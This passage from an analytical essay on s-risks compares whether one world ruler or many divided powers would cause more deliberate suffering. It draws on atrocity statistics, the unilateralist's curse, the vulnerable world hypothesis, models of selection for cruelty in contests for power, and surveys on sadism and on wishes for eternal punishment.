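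Cruelty must also give more satisfaction per dollar than any other want that never fills up. Someone who gets 0.025 units of satisfaction from a dollar spent on temples and 0.024 from a dollar spent on torment will build only temples, however rich they become. A very small change in taste could move all of that money to torment. Such an all-or-nothing switch is unrealistic, but the model does suggest that someone with a mild, permanent taste for cruelty won't necessarily cause vast suffering just because they become immensely rich.

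If rulers always spent a fixed share of their resources on cruelty, say 3 percent, harm would grow in proportion to resources, and dividing the world would make no difference. Forethought notes that people today seem to treat moral causes this way, spending a fairly fixed fraction of their resources on them and hardly changing it when they learn that some charities are far more effective than they had thought. If a ruler's desire for cruelty can be fully satisfied, however, division could increase the harm, because many rulers would each have a separate appetite to satisfy. MacAskill and Assadi describe a similar pattern in the wish to be the richest person alive. One person can satisfy this wish completely, but many people who share it will never have enough.

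Cruel rulers may be a mix of both kinds. Suppose 99 in 100 are sated after 5 units and 1 in 100 is insatiable. With R = 100, the singleton's expected harm is 0.05 × (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100), or about 0.3, while that of 20 powers is still 5. The sated majority does most of this harm, and division makes the expected total nearly 17 times larger. With R = 1,000,000, the singleton's expected harm is about 500 and that of 20 powers is about 505. Division adds only 1 percent here because almost all the expected harm comes from the insatiable minority, whose harm is proportional to their resources.

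So if at least some cruelty has no limit, the assumption that harm grows in proportion to resources fits vast future resources better than it fits today's states. The insatiable minority could also end up with more than its original share. Forethought expects people whose wants can be satisfied to trade away most of their resources to people whose wants can't, much as the easygoers give up distant space in its auction model.

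The divided world could be much worse if people can agree to fund something together. In Forethought's example, each person also gets a tiny benefit, 5 × 10⁻¹² units per dollar spent, from something they all want to exist. Nobody acting alone would pay for it. But if all 10 billion people agree to contribute, each extra dollar a person gives is matched by everyone else, for a total of $10 billion. That total is worth 0.05 units to each person, more than they would get by spending the dollar on simulations. Each person then spends only $100 on basic goods, and together they put $99 trillion into the shared project.

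Forethought mostly has a flourishing civilisation in mind as the shared project, but it also mentions that people might jointly pay for excessive punishment of wrongdoers. In that case, a lone ruler with these preferences would spend nothing on punishment, while 10 billion cooperating owners would spend 99 percent of the world's wealth on it. Forethought doesn't expect harmful projects to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed to one another. Also, with these numbers, the owners would pay for punishment only if more than 5 billion of them wanted the same punishment, which would be hard to achieve because they would have to agree on who deserves it.

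### The worst atrocities since 1800

We can roughly check this against past atrocities. Althaus and colleagues listed 116 atrocities since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together these killed 266 million people, 181 million (68 percent) of them in the ten worst. The ten worst killed an average of about 18 million people each, compared with about 800,000 for the other 106.

These totals cover only intentional mass killing, so they leave out pandemics and accidental famines. They include the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, because there is evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse to crush independence movements. They exclude the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, with around 30 million deaths, and the famines of British India, with 25 to 30 million, because Althaus and colleagues judge that nobody engineered them. Any one of these would have been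 large enough to change the top ten.

The figures for the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt in China, and for King Leopold's Congo, cover all deaths because the records are too poor to separate violence from disease and hunger. Althaus and colleagues think violence directly caused only about half of the deaths in the two Chinese wars. They also split the Second World War into three entries and leave out the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people but mostly before 1800. They discuss which kinds of regime did the killing but don't compare large states with small ones.

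A few enormous events among many smaller ones are only weak evidence of convexity. States differ greatly in population, so if every murderous regime killed the same fraction of its people, the largest regimes would still account for most of the deaths. Extreme events are also normal in human conflict. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* describes how conflict deaths routinely follow heavy-tailed distributions, in which very deadly events are far more common than a bell curve would predict. It attributes this pattern to fighting groups merging and breaking apart, which has nothing to do with how much suffering any leader wants.

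### Deaths per head

A more useful comparison is the share of its people that a regime kills. If population stands in for resources, this share is the harm per unit of resources, the quantity that decides between one ruler and many. Rummel estimated it for every regime he believed had murdered at least a million people in the twentieth century up to 1987. Among them were:

| Regime | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of population per year |
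|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia (Khmer Rouge) | 1975–79 | 2.0 | 8.16% |
| Soviet Union | 1917–87 | 61.9 | 0.42% |
| China (communist) | 1949–87 | 35.2 | 0.12% |
| Yugoslavia (Tito) | 1944–87 | 1.1 | 0.12% |
| Vietnam | 1945–87 | 1.7 | 0.10% |
| Pakistan | 1958–87 | 1.5 | 0.06% |

The Khmer Rouge killed more than 31 percent of Cambodians in less than four years. Neither of the two giants came close to that rate, and Rummel notes that their yearly rates are so low because their populations are huge. On its face, this is evidence for concavity.

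Part of the gap arises because the Soviet and Chinese rates are averaged over whole regimes, including long periods after Stalin and Mao died. But even if every Soviet killing at home had taken place in Stalin's 29 years, the rate would be only about 1 percent a year. If all the Chinese killings had taken place in Mao's 27 years, the rate would be less than 0.2 percent a year.

The death tolls are very uncertain. Rummel wrote that he would be amazed if later research came within 10 percent of his figures. He gave a range of 600,000 to 3 million for the Khmer Rouge, and of 6 million to almost 103 million for communist China. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, puts the worldwide total since 1900 between 80 and 200 million. Still, even the lowest Cambodian estimate means that about 2.4 percent of the population was killed each year, compared with about 0.35 percent for the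 highest Chinese estimate. Many historians consider Rummel's Soviet figure much too high, but a lower Soviet toll would widen the gap with Cambodia.

The list's minimum of a million deaths undermines the comparison more. A government with 6 million subjects has to kill a sixth of them to reach that minimum, while one with 770 million has to kill only about one in 770. The list therefore leaves out every small state with a moderate rate of killing, and the small states that remain look exceptionally deadly. The minimum of 100,000 deaths in the list by Althaus and colleagues has a similar but weaker effect. There are also many more small states than giant ones, so the most extreme rate would probably belong to a small state even if size made no difference. Yugoslavia, Vietnam and Pakistan were all far smaller than the Soviet Union but had lower rates of killing.

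We can conclude little from a scaling exponent based on these figures, because it depends mainly on whether we count the length of a regime as part of the harm it does. We clearly should count it for a ruler who might last for ever. Rummel's numbers imply average populations of about 6 million in Cambodia, 190 million in the Soviet Union and 770 million in China. The three regimes killed roughly 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 million of their own people a year. Comparing Cambodia's yearly deaths with those of either larger country gives an exponent of about 0.1, which would mean that harm hardly grows with size. If we count deaths over the whole life of each regime, Cambodia and the Soviet Union give an exponent of almost exactly 1, and Cambodia and China give 0.6.

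### Studies of many countries

Broader samples avoid some of the problems of picking out the worst regimes. Poe and Tate (1994) studied state repression, such as torture, political imprisonment and killings, in 153 countries during the 1980s. Their regression controlled for how repressive each country had been the year before. Democracy and involvement in civil or international war had large effects. More populous countries were somewhat more repressive, but this effect was smaller.

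That could be weak evidence for convexity, but it may only reflect how researchers measure repression. Studies like this one use human rights reports to grade countries on a scale. A country with ten times as many people will produce more reports of torture even if each person's risk is the same, and graders may not fully correct for that. In *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights In Empirical Research*, Hill (2013) complains that researchers agree on a list of acts that violate personal integrity rights but have not properly defined the rights themselves. Without an agreed definition, it is hard to say what twice as much repression would mean.

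Research on war tends to support concavity. *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* (Oka, Kissel and colleagues, 2017) found that larger societies send a smaller share of their people to fight and lose a smaller share in conflict. The paper models this as a chain of power laws, in which population determines the size of the fighting force, which in turn determines casualties. According to Inverse, the data cover more than 400 conflicts and 295 societies, going back to 2500 BC. Oka gives North Korea as an example of a small society and counts 20 percent of its citizens as part of the fighting force. He doesn't think this means that North Koreans are unusually violent. Large societies can't mobilise the same proportion of their people.

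The study is about how many people die in wars, including the soldiers on both sides, not how much harm a ruler wants to do. It is relevant to cruelty only if a cruel ruler needs many helpers and has the same trouble recruiting them in a large country. A ruler with machines to do the work might not have that trouble.

### What deaths can't tell us

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret because deaths are often a poor measure of deliberate suffering. A ruler who wants people to suffer has a reason to keep them alive. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that torture is probably the most relevant kind of harm for risks of astronomical suffering, but they counted deaths because deaths are much easier to measure. They give the example of North Korea, which has caused "only" a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades while running a network of political prison camps and keeping most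 of its 26 million people in misery.

Many killers didn't want suffering for its own sake. A reader commenting on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected that the Mongols killed on a vast scale to build an empire, without thinking of their enemies as evil. Similarly, in the model in Eswaran's *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2021), groups commit atrocities to gain territory, and hostility between religions, ethnic groups or ideologies adds to that motive. His data for 1800 to 2020 show that all three kinds of identity are associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. Death tolls reflect both the wish for land and the hatred, and there is no reason to expect the two to grow with resources in the same way.

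Large and small states also differ in much besides size. Cambodia in 1975 was poor, had just come out of a civil war, and had rulers who wanted to remake society at once. Any of these could explain its death rate better than its small population does. Such differences can matter a great deal. North and South Korea began as halves of one country, but South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer and vastly freer, which Althaus and colleagues attribute largely to the ideology of the North's rulers. A comparison of large and small states would have to account for such differences to isolate the effect of size.

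Finally, there has never been a singleton. Even Qing China in the early nineteenth century ruled only about a third of humanity, so an exponent estimated from past states would have to hold well beyond the range of the data. All those states also had neighbours, which affected how long their rulers lasted, whereas a cruel singleton could not lose power to a foreign invasion. Invasions brought down both the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao, who ruled much larger countries than Cambodia, stayed in power until they died. The Khmer Rouge killed fewer people in total than Stalin or Mao partly because Vietnam invaded after less than four years.

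## When one cruel actor is enough

Some kinds of harm may take only a small share of the world's resources. In the extreme case, an actor with a twentieth of those resources could cause as much suffering as an actor with all of them. Expected suffering would then depend on the chance that at least one actor is cruel, regardless of the size of that actor's share.

Suppose each of n powers has a probability p of being cruel, independently of the others. Any given power has a chance of 1−p of not being cruel, and the chance that none of them is cruel is (1−p)^n. The chance that at least one is cruel is therefore

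1 − (1−p)^n.

With p = 0.05, this is 5 percent for a single ruler, 64 percent for 20 powers and over 99 percent for 100.

How much expected suffering rises depends on whether a second cruel power adds anything. If all the cruel powers would torment the same victims, the first might do all the harm there is to do. Total harm is then a fixed amount H, and expected harm is H × [1 − (1−p)^n]. If each cruel power finds or creates its own victims, the harm adds up, and expected harm is npH. That is the earlier scaling rule with an exponent of zero. With p = 0.05 and H = 100, expected harm is:

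| Number of powers | Proportional harm | Fixed total harm | Harm that adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 23 | 25 |
| 20 | 5 | 64 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 99 | 500 |

The last two columns differ only because several powers may be cruel at once. If p were one in a thousand, that would rarely happen, and expected harm with 20 powers would be 1.98 in one column and 2 in the other.

### Not knowing how common cruelty is

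These figures assume a known rate of 5 percent, but nobody knows what share of rulers would be cruel if they were free to be. Suppose the rate, p, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.10. A single ruler still has a 5 percent chance of being cruel. With 20 powers, the chance that at least one is cruel is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 44 percent instead of 64 percent. Adding more powers can never raise it above 50 percent, because there is an even chance that no ruler would be cruel.

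Uncertainty about p matters because it correlates the powers' cruelty. If we learned that one power was cruel, we would know that p was 0.10 and would suspect the others more. The correlation between any two powers is only about 0.05, but it lowers the chance that at least one is cruel by 20 percentage points. With a correlation of 1, that chance would stay at 5 percent for any number of powers.

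Connections between the powers changed only the spread of outcomes when harm was proportional, but they also change the average if total harm is fixed. Twenty states that share one ideology are then safer in expectation than 20 unrelated ones, because there is one chance for cruelty to arise instead of 20. If harm adds up, connections don't change the average, which stays at 100 for 20 powers.

*Risk factors for s-risks*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists diverging values as a risk factor, partly because when future actors' values differ more, it is more likely that some of them have very bad values.

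### When a share is too small

The risk stops rising if the harm takes some minimum share of the world's resources, m. As long as there are no more than 1/m equal powers, each can do the harm alone. With more than that, none can. If m is 5 percent, the chance that some power is both cruel and able to act is 64 percent with 20 powers and zero with 21. The risk peaks just before it disappears:

| Minimum share (m) | Number of powers at the peak | Chance that at least one is cruel |
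|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 10% | 10 | 40% |
| 5% | 20 | 64% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% |

Anyone who wants to make the world safer by dividing its resources therefore needs a good estimate of m, the share needed to cause the harm. If m is only 1 percent, going from one power to 50 makes things much worse, and only going beyond 100 helps. When shares are unequal, we should count only the powers that hold at least m.

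Very small shares also protect us only from powers acting alone. Suppose m is 10 percent and cruel powers can pool their resources. With 10 powers, the risk is 40 percent. With 11, two cruel powers are needed, and the risk falls to 10 percent. With 20, two are still enough, and the risk is back up to 26 percent. If resources are divided among more and more powers, the cruel powers' combined share will settle near 5 percent, which is below m. If m were 1 percent, though, that share would exceed it, and no amount of division would help.

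Such an alliance might be hard to form. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that fanatics of different ideologies typically see each other as existential enemies. But Althaus and colleagues also point out that Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call a public good "weakest-link" when it depends on the worst performer. In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each owner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island. Hirshleifer contrasted this with "best-shot" goods, which depend only on the best performer. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both with a besieged city. If the city has one wall of uneven height, its safety may depend on the lowest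 point, but if it has several walls, one behind another, only the highest may matter.

If a single cruel power can ruin a world without deliberate suffering, that world is a weakest-link good. The suffering is then a best-shot good for anyone who wants it, because one success is enough. Kovenock and Roberson describe terrorist targets in similar terms and quote the IRA's statement, "We only have to be lucky once," which it made after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher.

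Varian shows that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people join them, if effort is more burdensome for some people than for others. Reliability depends on whoever finds effort most burdensome, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome. Adding powers is dangerous here because it adds variety. If everyone is identical, the number of people makes no difference, which matches the result for perfectly correlated powers.

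The motives in Hirshleifer's model fit cruelty less well. Nobody on Anarchia wants a flood, and an owner who neglects their dyke is flooded along with everyone else. In Varian's model, people willingly match their neighbours' efforts, up to the level they would choose for themselves. A cruel power wants what the others are trying to prevent, so it has no such reason to match their restraint.

Brooks argues in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that even Anarchia isn't really a weakest-link case. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. An owner who wants more protection can build a dyke along the border between the two halves as well as along the coast. This makes the dyke 50% longer, but the owner's land no longer floods when the neighbour's dyke is too low.

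Strong borders between powers are like this inner dyke. They may keep a cruel power from harming its neighbours, limiting the harm to what it can do with its own share, but they don't protect the people it rules. CLR makes the same point about a future in which defence is much easier than attack, where each power is safe from invasion but can still harm its own people. This leaves open whether the neighbours could do anything to help them.

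### The unilateralist's curse

The chance that at least one actor does harm also rises with the number of actors when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the particles, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree. When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everybody, and in a larger group that member is likely to be more mistaken.

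In their model, each agent wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but can only estimate its value. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each agent has about a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With p = 0.16, the at-least-one formula gives about a 50 percent chance that someone acts in a group of four, and a 97 percent chance in a group of 20.

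One of their historical examples shows how few resources an actor may need to cause great damage. In 1859, a wealthy Australian grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, thinking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and spread without further help from Austin, destroying large areas of farmland, so the size of his estate hardly affected the damage.

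The curse comes from errors of judgment, so Bostrom and colleagues propose remedies that improve judgment or give the decision to others. The agents can share their evidence or vote. They can also become more cautious, because someone who finds that they alone favour an action has probably overestimated its value. These remedies would do little to stop a cruel actor, who may understand the consequences and want them. Fanatics are a partial exception, because some sincerely believe that they are serving the common good, but the remedies depend on self-doubt, and fanatics are certain that they are right.

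The two problems also differ in what we lose by preventing people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do no good. They admit that it isn't clear whether history would have gone better if such people had conformed. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession against them. Acts meant to cause suffering have no comparable record of benefits.

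### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The actors in the unilateralist's curse differ only in their judgment. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers actors who also differ in their aims. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

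Bostrom calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people and groups, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The hypothesis covers several kinds of danger. If a technology made mass destruction easy for ordinary people, a tiny residual would be enough, because so many people would have the means. If only a few powerful states could cause the destruction, the danger would come mainly from situations that tempted even ordinary governments, such as a chance to win a war by striking first. Bostrom notes that a handful of states with this ability wouldn't be so alarming if only one in a million would choose to use it. At that rate, the formula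 gives a 1 in 200,000 chance that at least one of five states would act, while among 8 billion people at least one almost certainly would.

Cruel powers in a divided world are few, like the few states, and have unusual motives, like the residual. This is worrying only if cruelty is much more common among rulers than one in a million. If any individual could do the harm, not just rulers, a loosely governed singleton would contain as many potential culprits as a world of 200 states. The number of powers would then matter only through how well each kind of world policed its people.

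Making cruelty rarer also helps less when one actor is enough. With proportional harm, halving p, the chance that each power is cruel, halves expected suffering. With a fixed total harm and 100 powers, halving p from 5 to 2.5 percent only lowers the chance of harm from 99 to 92 percent. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because we don't know how many destructive people it would take. Halving the residual prevents disaster only if the number required lies between its old size and its new one. If that number is equally likely to fall in each of four orders of magnitude, the chance that it falls within any particular factor of two is only about 7.5 percent.

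The size of the residual might also depend on how the world is governed. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism pushes people into it. If so, a singleton that relied on severe repression to control dangerous people would also create more of them. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the argument is a good reason not to assume that p is the same under every form of government.

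CLR thinks that much of Bostrom's analysis carries over to s-risks, with one important difference. Extinction could happen on the way to advanced technology, so the order in which inventions arrive matters a great deal. S-risks depend on how civilisation behaves once it has settled down and every possible technology exists. Suffering that lasts for millions of years also needs a continuing supply of resources to keep victims alive or simulated minds running, whereas a single act can destroy a city. This need for resources makes vast suffering look more like proportional harm than like Bostrom's disasters.

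### One percent of the universe

The warning by Althaus and colleagues about fanatics with 1 percent of the accessible universe is just as compatible with harm that grows in proportion to resources as with one cruel actor being enough. Suppose the accessible universe contained a billion galaxies and a cruel power filled every galaxy it held with suffering. If it held 1 percent of them, it would fill 10 million galaxies, which would be a catastrophe but only a hundredth of the suffering it would cause if it held them all.

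To show that one cruel actor is enough in this section's sense, we would need a reason to think that fanatics with all resources would do little more harm than fanatics with 1 percent. Althaus and colleagues don't argue for this. They find it less reassuring for fanatics to hold only a small share in the far future than today, but that could be just because the future is much larger.

The definition of an s-risk may add to the confusion because it contains a threshold. Suppose harm is proportional and a twentieth of the universe is easily enough to cause an s-risk. With p = 0.05, the chance that some s-risk happens is 5 percent under a singleton and 64 percent with 20 powers. Someone who wants to minimize that chance will prefer the singleton, even though expected suffering is the same in both cases. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler lists the number of agents with lasting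 control over the future and the relative power of sadism as separate risk factors. The number of agents directly affects expected deliberate suffering if one cruel actor is enough, but if harm is proportional, it does so only indirectly, for example through conflict.

A small power could do nearly as much harm as a singleton if what it released spread by itself, as Austin's rabbits did. But this would be harder for a permanent fanatical enclave, because the strong defences and vast distances that might keep it safe from its neighbours would also help to protect them from it. If attack were easier, the harm could spread further, but the enclave would be less likely to survive.

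Even a small chance that one cruel actor is enough could matter. Suppose we are 90 percent confident that harm is proportional to resources but think there is a 10 percent chance that any cruel power, however small its share, would cause the full 100 units. Expected suffering is 5 with a singleton and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 64 = 10.9 with 20 powers. If we instead assigned the 10 percent chance to harm rising with the square of resources, division would lower expected suffering only from 5 to about 4.5. The increase can be much larger than the reduction because a singleton's expected suffering is only 5 of a possible 100 units, so division can lower it by at most 5 but raise it by as much as 95.

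This imbalance depends on the small power being able to do everything a singleton could. If each could cause at most 5 units of suffering in the same situation, the 10 percent chance would make a difference of only 0.3, with expected suffering of about 4.5 under a singleton and 4.8 with 20 powers.

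## Whether cruel people win more power when there is one prize

In the calculations so far, every ruler had the same chance of being cruel, whether they ruled the whole world or a twentieth of it. But people compete for power, and a contender who is willing to lie, betray and kill has options that others don't. If the contest for the whole world favours such people more than the contests for its parts do, a sole ruler is more likely to be cruel than a local one.

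### The selection weight

Suppose many people compete for a position and a share p of them are cruel. Each cruel contender is w times as likely to win as each of the others, and w is called the selection weight. It works like a lottery in which a cruel contender holds w tickets and anyone else holds one. If p is 0.02 and w is 5, a field of 100 contains 2 cruel contenders with 10 tickets between them and 98 others with 98 tickets. The winner is cruel 10 times in 108, or about 9.3 percent of the time. In general,

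chance that the winner is cruel = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

If the winners then compete with the winners of similar contests, the weight applies again. Now 9.3 percent of the field is cruel, so a second round raises the chance of a cruel winner to about 34 percent. A third would raise it to 72 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of cruelty by w, taking them from 2:98 to 10:98, then 50:98, then 250:98.

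The table shows the chance of a cruel winner for a few values. A weight of 25 gives the same chance as two rounds with a weight of 5.

| Share of contenders who are cruel | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 11% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 9.3% | 34% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 74% |

The formula assumes many contenders. With p = 0.02 and only two contenders, usually neither is cruel, so a weight of 5 produces a cruel winner only 3.3 percent of the time. With ten contenders, this rises to 6.9 percent. A contest that anyone can enter can therefore select more strongly for cruelty than a contest between two princes, even if the weight is the same.

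The weight can also include how likely cruel people are to enter the contest and how long they stay in power. If they are twice as likely as other people to enter, twice as likely to win once they enter, and stay in power 25 percent longer, then the weight for who holds power at any given time is 2 × 2 × 1.25 = 5.

### When selection favours dividing the world

Suppose again that harm is proportional to resources, with 100 units in total. If twenty local dictators have each won a contest with p = 0.02 and w = 5, each has a 9.3 percent chance of being cruel, and expected suffering is 9.3. A sole ruler who won one equally harsh contest for everything has the same chance of being cruel, so expected suffering is also 9.3. In both cases, selection makes expected suffering nearly five times what it would be if rulers were chosen at random.

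Dividing the world helps if the contest to rule all of it favors cruel people more than the contest to rule a region. Suppose a world ruler must first win one of 20 regions and then defeat the other 19 winners. With a weight of 5 in both rounds, the final winner is cruel about 31 percent of the time (slightly less than the 34 percent above, because the final has only 20 contenders). Stopping after the regional round would cut expected suffering from 31 to 9.3. If the final were between just two superpowers, expected suffering under the sole ruler would be 15.

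Cruel people could also be less likely to win power when there is one prize. Governments might agree to create a single world office and fill it by a process that gives cruel candidates no advantage, perhaps a vote. Expected suffering would then be 2, compared with 9.3 under 20 warlords who had won power by fighting.

A single prize's stronger selection for cruel people also doesn't make division safer when one cruel actor is enough to cause the suffering. In the two-round example, the sole ruler is cruel 31 percent of the time, but at least one of the 20 regional winners is cruel 86 percent of the time.

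### How common cruelty is

Nobody has measured p, the share of contenders who would spend resources on deliberate suffering if they were free to. The nearest evidence comes from questionnaires. *What is malevolence?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a public dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries. They answered 16 questions designed to measure the "Dark Factor", a general tendency that may underlie all the dark traits. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 12 percent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. More than a fifth said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would then get two.

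These numbers probably overstate p. "Some people" could mean a single hated relative, and someone who wants one person to suffer may not want a whole continent to suffer. Far fewer people give dark answers overall. Among more than two million visitors to the Dark Factor website, only about 3 percent scored at least as high as someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one. But people have reasons to hide such wishes, and visitors to a website about dark personalities aren't a random sample.

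*Sadism and Personality Disorders* puts the rate of mild, everyday sadism at around 7 percent in student samples. In a LessWrong debate about the dangers of letting one person or a small group command powerful AI, one participant guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people are plainly sadistic towards most other beings. The two figures are compatible, because someone can enjoy a brutal sport or a rival's humiliation without wanting everybody to suffer.

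There is better data on psychopathy. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5 percent of adults are psychopaths. Estimates from individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 percent and depended heavily on the test. Studies that used the standard clinical checklist, or a short version of it, gave 1.2 percent, while the others gave 5.4 percent. The checklist grew out of research on prisoners and gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, so it may miss psychopaths who stay out of trouble.

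But a psychopath may be indifferent to suffering without wanting it. The review *Psychopathy and Sadism* links sadism mainly to emotional insensitivity, lack of remorse and grandiosity, and less to other psychopathic traits. Rates of psychopathy are therefore a poor substitute for p.

The uncertainty about p makes a large difference to how likely a ruler is to be cruel. With a weight of 5, the chance of a cruel winner is about 5 percent if p is 1 percent, and 51 percent if p is 17 percent. It also affects how much dividing the world can help. If p is 1 percent, stopping after one round instead of two cuts the chance from 20 to 5 percent. If p is 17 percent, stopping early cuts the chance proportionally less, from 84 to 51 percent, because so many contenders are cruel to begin with.

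### The wish for eternal punishment

For the survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues asked people what they would want done to others on a vast scale, which is closer to the kind of cruelty that matters here. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the answers of 1,084. They dropped people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave no plausible age, or gave badly inconsistent answers, such as saying that 60 percent of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and that 60 percent deserves unbearable pain for ever.

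The participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The statements were that if hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people for ever; that the world should have a system that makes people who deserve it feel unbearable pain for ever; and that the participant would create such a system if they could.

Agreeing wasn't enough to count as what Althaus and colleagues call "consistent and concerning". A participant also had to choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme pain, and to say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. The shares who met all three conditions were:

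| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The extra conditions lowered the percentages a lot. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Some of the others may have wanted hell as a deterrent without wanting anyone to stay there. Many probably answered carelessly. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample passed the checks, the lowest rate of any country, so comparisons between countries are shaky. The samples weren't representative either. On one of the two recruitment platforms, 39 percent of the Americans were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent on the other.

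Even a sincere answer may not predict what somebody would do. The participants were paid and had a reason to hurry, and Althaus and colleagues suspect that many saw the question as little more than a chance to condemn evil people. Agreeing is also much easier than building a hell, which would, at least until now, have taken years of work, many helpers and the ability to bear watching the result. They reply that powerful AI could remove most of these obstacles, so that a ruler would only have to answer a question about what they want. They compare this to the bombing of Hiroshima, whose pilots probably could not have killed the city's people by hand.

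If one in ten of the people who gave consistent answers about hell would act on them, p would be between about 1 and 2.5 percent. One in ten is a guess, and we can't tell from the survey whether it should be one in two or one in a thousand.

### Whether leaders have darker traits than other people

Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé checked the popular portrayal of executives as psychopaths against 92 studies and found a weak relationship between psychopathic tendencies and leadership. According to Medical Xpress (2018), they concluded that people with these tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but found nothing to suggest that psychopaths fill every executive suite. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they add that organisations seem to be failing to screen such people out, at least when they are men. Women who behave in stereotypically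 male ways tend to be penalised for it.

Narcissism shows a similar pattern. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but no more effective as leaders, and that their extraversion explains why they rise. This means that people aren't choosing leaders for their narcissism as such, but the leaders are still more narcissistic than everyone else, and the reason doesn't affect the selection weight.

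Sanz-García and colleagues put psychopathy at 12.9 percent in samples from organisations and 1.9 percent in samples from the wider community. Taken at face value, these rates give a much larger effect, with a selection weight of nearly 8, but the organisational rate rests on three samples with 668 people in total, many of whom weren't leaders. In one sample, from an advertising agency, almost half the participants were low-level employees. The weight also falls to 1.7 if we use the 8.1 percent rate among university students as the baseline.

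There is little direct evidence about politicians. *What is malevolence?* cites a study of candidates for German state parliaments, who scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher on the Dark Factor than German students did, on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap is large, but it comes from a short self-report questionnaire, and students differ from candidates in many other ways.

Even if dark traits are only weakly linked to power on average, the most extreme people could be several times more likely to end up in charge. Suppose dark traits follow a bell curve and the cruel are the darkest 2 percent of the population. If leaders score a fifth of a standard deviation higher than other people on average, a small difference, 3.2 percent of them will be past the same cut-off, and the weight w is about 1.6. If they score half a standard deviation higher, 6 percent will be past it, and w is about 3. If only the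 darkest 1 in 1,000 count as cruel, the same half of a standard deviation gives a w of nearly 5.

Not every dark trait helps people win power. The impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy is associated with prison, psychiatric admission and homelessness. These make high office harder to reach, so a ruthless person with self-control is a more plausible ruler than a reckless one.

Almost all of this evidence comes from democracies, many of them Western, and most of it from ordinary workplaces. *What is malevolence?* warns that in a place like North Korea, selection might be so strong that it barely matters how common malevolence is in the population. The formula shows the same effect at a weight of 1,000, where halving p from 2 percent to 1 percent only lowers the chance that the winner is cruel from 95 percent to 91 percent.

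### What a list of cruel dictators can show

The obvious evidence that autocracies strongly select for cruelty is the dictators themselves. Althaus and Baumann name Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceauşescu and Pol Pot as dictators with clearly elevated malevolent traits.

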